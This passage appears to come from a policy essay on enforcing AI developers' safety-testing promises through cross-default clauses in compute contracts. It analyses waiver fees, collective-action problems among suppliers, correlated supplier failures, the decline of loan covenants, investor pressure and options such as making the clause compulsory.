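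Google supplies Anthropic with computing power, has invested in it and sells competing models. Its investment gives it a reason to enforce the clause leniently, and its competing models give it a reason to enforce it strictly. An outsider would struggle to tell which motive had decided Google's response to a breach, and a developer that lost its contract would probably blame the rivalry.

A provider's staff may have their own reasons to overlook a breach. If the account manager earns a commission on the developer's spending, someone else should decide whether to ask for an investigation.

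### How a default becomes a fee

Schwarcz doubts that a harsh remedy leads to fair results in lending, even if neither side wants to use it and both therefore have a reason to compromise. Bankruptcy is usually much worse for the borrower than for its lenders, which spread their money across many loans, so the lenders can demand a lot for a waiver.

Some lenders don't want to compromise because the default gives them a way out of a bad commitment. Schwarcz describes a dispute over CB&I UK Ltd, which reached the English High Court in 2024. Lenders argued that a board resolution authorising a bankruptcy filing was an event of default, even if the company had taken no steps to file. A default would have let them stop providing new letters of credit and guarantees, which the company said would destroy its business. Schwarcz, who gave expert evidence in the case, suggests that a lender may prefer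 a borrower's bankruptcy to risking more money on it. Similarly, a cloud provider that had promised chips at last year's prices might welcome a customer's skipped safety test as a way out of the contract.

More often, the developer would pay the supplier to waive termination. Suppose termination would cost the developer $5 billion, while the supplier could earn an extra $200 million by finding a new customer. Any fee between those two figures would leave both better off than termination, and the untested model would stay on sale.

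Suppliers could waive a breach of a safety clause for a fee, such as the 1% that a lawyer described to Schwarcz. If three suppliers each had a $30 billion contract and charged 1%, the developer would pay $900 million. If it had gained $3 billion by releasing the model early, it would still be $2.1 billion ahead, and the suppliers would have a financial incentive to want another breach.

Cross-default also gives more bargaining power to the last supplier to agree to a waiver. Like the bondholders in the earlier example of late accounts, that supplier could, by refusing, undo the waivers the developer had already obtained. The model clause limits this by tying every counterparty's rights to the original breach and its cure.

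A ban on waiver fees would help, but the parties could disguise a fee as a price rise or a large new order. For a year after a supplier grants a waiver, the developer should therefore have to show the panel any change to its contract with that supplier. The panel could order the supplier to return any disguised fee.

### Waiting for someone else to act

Even suppliers that wanted the developer to run its tests might each wait for another to terminate its contract. Suppose terminating would cost any one of three suppliers $300 million, but would persuade the developer to run its tests from then on. All three suppliers would then gain $200 million each from the lower risk of lawsuits and new regulation. One termination would produce $600 million of benefits for $300 million, but no supplier would terminate, because the one that did would lose $100 million. If the benefit rose to $400 million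 each, any supplier would gain by terminating alone, but would still prefer that another did.

Bondholders face a similar problem and usually have a trustee to act for them. But Schwarcz points out that a default can create a conflict of interest for the trustee. Once an event of default occurs, the trustee has to meet a higher standard of care and investors may sue if they dislike its decisions, so it may prefer to conclude that nothing serious has happened.

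AI suppliers could appoint an agent to watch for breaches and ask the auditor to investigate. They should pay the agent for the extra work an investigation creates and protect it from lawsuits over honest mistakes, so it has less reason to ignore possible breaches. The agent shouldn't decide whether suppliers terminate, because a joint decision by competing suppliers could look like a boycott.

### How the losses could spread

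Suppliers may also fear what happens if they all act. *Pricing Portfolios of Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) models how companies that sell computing power can fail together. An outside shock, such as a regulator's order, can hit several at once, or the failure of one can cut off funding for others. One of the paper's examples is the circular financing among Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle.

Failures of this kind also reduce what lenders recover, because many chips come onto the market just as fewer companies can afford them. Investors can hedge against changes in the price of computing power and against default by some of the larger companies, but the paper finds that no traded index covers the risk of a whole group of connected suppliers failing together.

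A cross-default clause could cause such a shock by itself. Suppose three providers each own chips worth $10 billion and have each borrowed $8 billion against them. If only one provider loses the developer as a customer, it might sell its chips for $9 billion and repay its lenders in full. If all three lose the developer at once, each might get only $7 billion. Their lenders would lose $3 billion in total, although none of the providers had broken a promise.

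A provider's lenders would anticipate that it might end its contract with a developer under the safety clause. Many loans require a borrower to get its lenders' consent before ending an important contract, so a provider might be unable to enforce the clause even if it wanted to, and the developer would know that. Linking more suppliers makes the threat less believable, because they would do more damage to themselves by enforcing the clause together.

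The model clause adds to this risk by letting every counterparty give notice on the same day. A drafter could instead let suppliers terminate only one at a time, at least 90 days apart, in an order set out in the contracts. The market would have time to absorb the chips, and the developer would have another chance to cure the breach before losing its next supplier. However, the developer could decide that it can bear losing the first supplier and carry on.

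### What happened to similar promises in loans

Lenders have tried for decades to influence how companies behave, and their recent record isn't encouraging. *The Lost Promise of Private Ordering* (Hwang, Nili and McClane, 2024) examines 7,638 loan agreements that American public companies signed between 2011 and 2021. Besides financial limits, it covers covenants about how a company runs itself, the closest equivalent to a promise to test AI models.

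| Term | Earlier in the period | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with limits on deals between the company and its insiders | 60% | Just above 20% |
| Loans with an environmental covenant | 73% | Just under 57% |
| Borrowers that had to monitor other companies' environmental compliance | 34% | 13% |
| Borrowers whose lenders could meet managers at any time | 23% | 14% |

The covenants that survived often became weaker. Among loans that still limited insider deals, the share requiring an outside expert to certify some of those deals fell from 7% to 2%, while the share exempting deals below a set dollar amount rose from 3% to 17%. Environmental covenants increasingly covered only problems serious enough to affect the whole company, which made them hard to enforce.

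The lawyers whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed blamed competition among lenders. After the Federal Reserve issued guidance in 2013 meant to make banks more careful, some banks stopped lending to riskier borrowers. Private equity and hedge funds, which the guidance didn't cover, won that business by offering looser terms. By the time a new administration effectively cancelled the guidance in 2017, the looser terms were established. Many of the new lenders also planned to sell their loans, so they preferred simple contracts that were easy to trade.

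Developers are short of computing power in 2026, so compute suppliers can ask for terms that developers dislike. If chips become plentiful, suppliers could also drop the safety clause, because a supplier without it could take customers from one that keeps it. Anyone who wants the clause therefore has a reason to put it into long-term contracts now.

The study also found, however, that the share of loans with these covenants stayed fairly constant among the twenty largest lenders, which tend to deal with the same borrowers repeatedly. A few big cloud companies that expect to supply a developer for many years might similarly keep a safety clause that smaller competitors abandon. Lenders that keep a whole loan also bargain for closer oversight, because they bear the full loss if it fails.

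A covenant can be useful without ending a loan. Lenders typically waive a breach in return for corrective action, and Hwang and colleagues cite research by Nini, Smith and Sufi that links such renegotiations to better company performance afterwards. But lenders mostly ask for changes that help them get repaid, so it's less clear that a cloud provider would use its bargaining power to get a safety test run.

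Newer sustainability covenants, which can earn borrowers a discount, became more common while the older environmental covenants were declining. Only 26 borrowers in the sample had a sustainability covenant before 2021, and another 72 agreed to one that year. Borrowers seem more willing to accept a promise that can earn them a discount than one that can put them in default, so the discount for certified developers discussed earlier may be an easier place to start.

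### AI covenants for lenders

Lawyers have begun to suggest AI covenants for ordinary loans. In National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026), the law firm Goulston & Storrs advises lenders to consider requiring companies that depend heavily on AI to maintain "reasonable AI governance frameworks", internal controls and risk-management policies. It also suggests asking for reports of serious model failures, data incidents, lawsuits and inquiries by regulators.

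The firm reasons that weak oversight of AI could disrupt a borrower's business or damage its reputation, so a breach of the covenant would give the lender an early warning, much as late accounts do. Lenders therefore have an ordinary commercial reason to ask about AI safety that cloud providers often lack.

But requiring a "reasonable" framework sets a low standard. A developer could probably meet it by publishing a policy and appointing someone to oversee it, even if it then skipped a test. The drafter could raise the standard by defining a reasonable framework as one that includes the tests in Schedule 1. As with the Equator Principles, a breach could then trigger ordinary cross-default clauses in the developer's other loans.

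Goulston & Storrs doesn't expect AI covenants to become a uniform market standard soon. Until they do, a developer that dislikes one can look for a lender that doesn't ask for it.

### Would investors let a developer bind itself?

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher recounts that they based this on how companies pay for frontier AI. Training the most capable models takes billions of dollars, mostly from investors and compute providers that want a return and won't tolerate safety promises that threaten it. Even a developer that cares about safety must therefore act like a profit-maximising company, or lose the money and chips it needs to stay at the frontier.

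The argument is particularly damaging to cross-default because the clause would rely on some of the same companies for enforcement. If compute providers want a model released as soon as possible, they have little reason to punish a developer for releasing it early. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any employees who followed, and he was back in charge within days. A supplier with that much influence could enforce a safety clause very effectively, but Microsoft used its influence to get Altman reinstated.

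Gallagher thinks events have supported the prediction, and cites Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause. Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay in training its next model, announced in November 2026, is evidence against it, because a company that cared only about short-term profit would have had little reason to wait. But investors can accept a voluntary delay much more easily than a contract that could make the company lose a data centre.

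Nottingham argues in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* that policymakers shouldn't model developers as simply maximising profit, partly because rules built on that assumption could drive out companies with a public mission. A reader replied that public benefit corporations, a legal form for such companies, only have to balance their mission against investors' interests, and that their constant need for money gives them a strong reason to keep investors happy. The reply seems stronger for a developer that must raise tens of billions of dollars than for one that could pay for its next model from its own profits.

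Investors' interests can also change. Hermle and Leicht accept that safety work often improves a product, and their argument is mainly about precautions beyond what a company's legal liability would justify. If courts or legislatures made developers pay for more of the harm their models cause, a safety clause would protect investors' money as well as the public, so investors would have a reason to sign it and sometimes to enforce it.

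### Making the clause compulsory

If a legislature required the clause in every large compute contract, developers would not fall behind by signing it, and suppliers could not win customers by leaving it out. The clause's penalty could also be much larger than a fine. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53 with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

The law would have to cover nearly all suppliers, including foreign ones that serve American developers. Otherwise, developers could move to the suppliers it left out, repeating the Federal Reserve's experience. The law would also need to restrict waivers, because a company forced to sign a clause could still choose not to use it.

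If lawmakers were willing to require the clause, they could instead give a regulator the power to halt a release or impose larger fines, which would be more direct and wouldn't depend on suppliers with mixed motives. The clause would still be useful where regulators were slow or short of experts, but Congress seems unlikely to require it soon. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks, and the accord it negotiated in September is voluntary.

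A compulsory clause would also be only as good as the promises it enforced. Hermle and Leicht warn that turning companies' own frameworks into law lets the companies shape the rules, and may lead politicians to think they have already dealt with the problem. Gallagher suggests separating standard-writing from oversight, as in American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar board could write the list of tests in Schedule 1, so that a developer couldn't escape the clause by promising less.

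Insurance would need less political agreement. A landlord or lender could require the developer to carry liability cover, and the insurer could make that cover conditional on the listed tests. Unlike a cloud provider, the insurer would lose money if an untested model caused harm, but only up to the policy limit. In the earlier example of a model with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the expected harm was $100 million. An insurer whose policy paid at most $1 billion would expect to lose only $100,000, so it might not spend much on checking the tests.

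A government body such as a health service or defence ministry could also refuse to buy a developer's models unless the developer's main compute contracts contained the clause. It could insist on receiving any notice of a breach, so that suppliers couldn't waive the breach without its knowledge. Unlike a cloud provider, the government wouldn't profit from selling the developer more computing power. But it would depend on the developer's models, so a defence ministry in the middle of a conflict might overlook a skipped test as readily as a cloud provider would.
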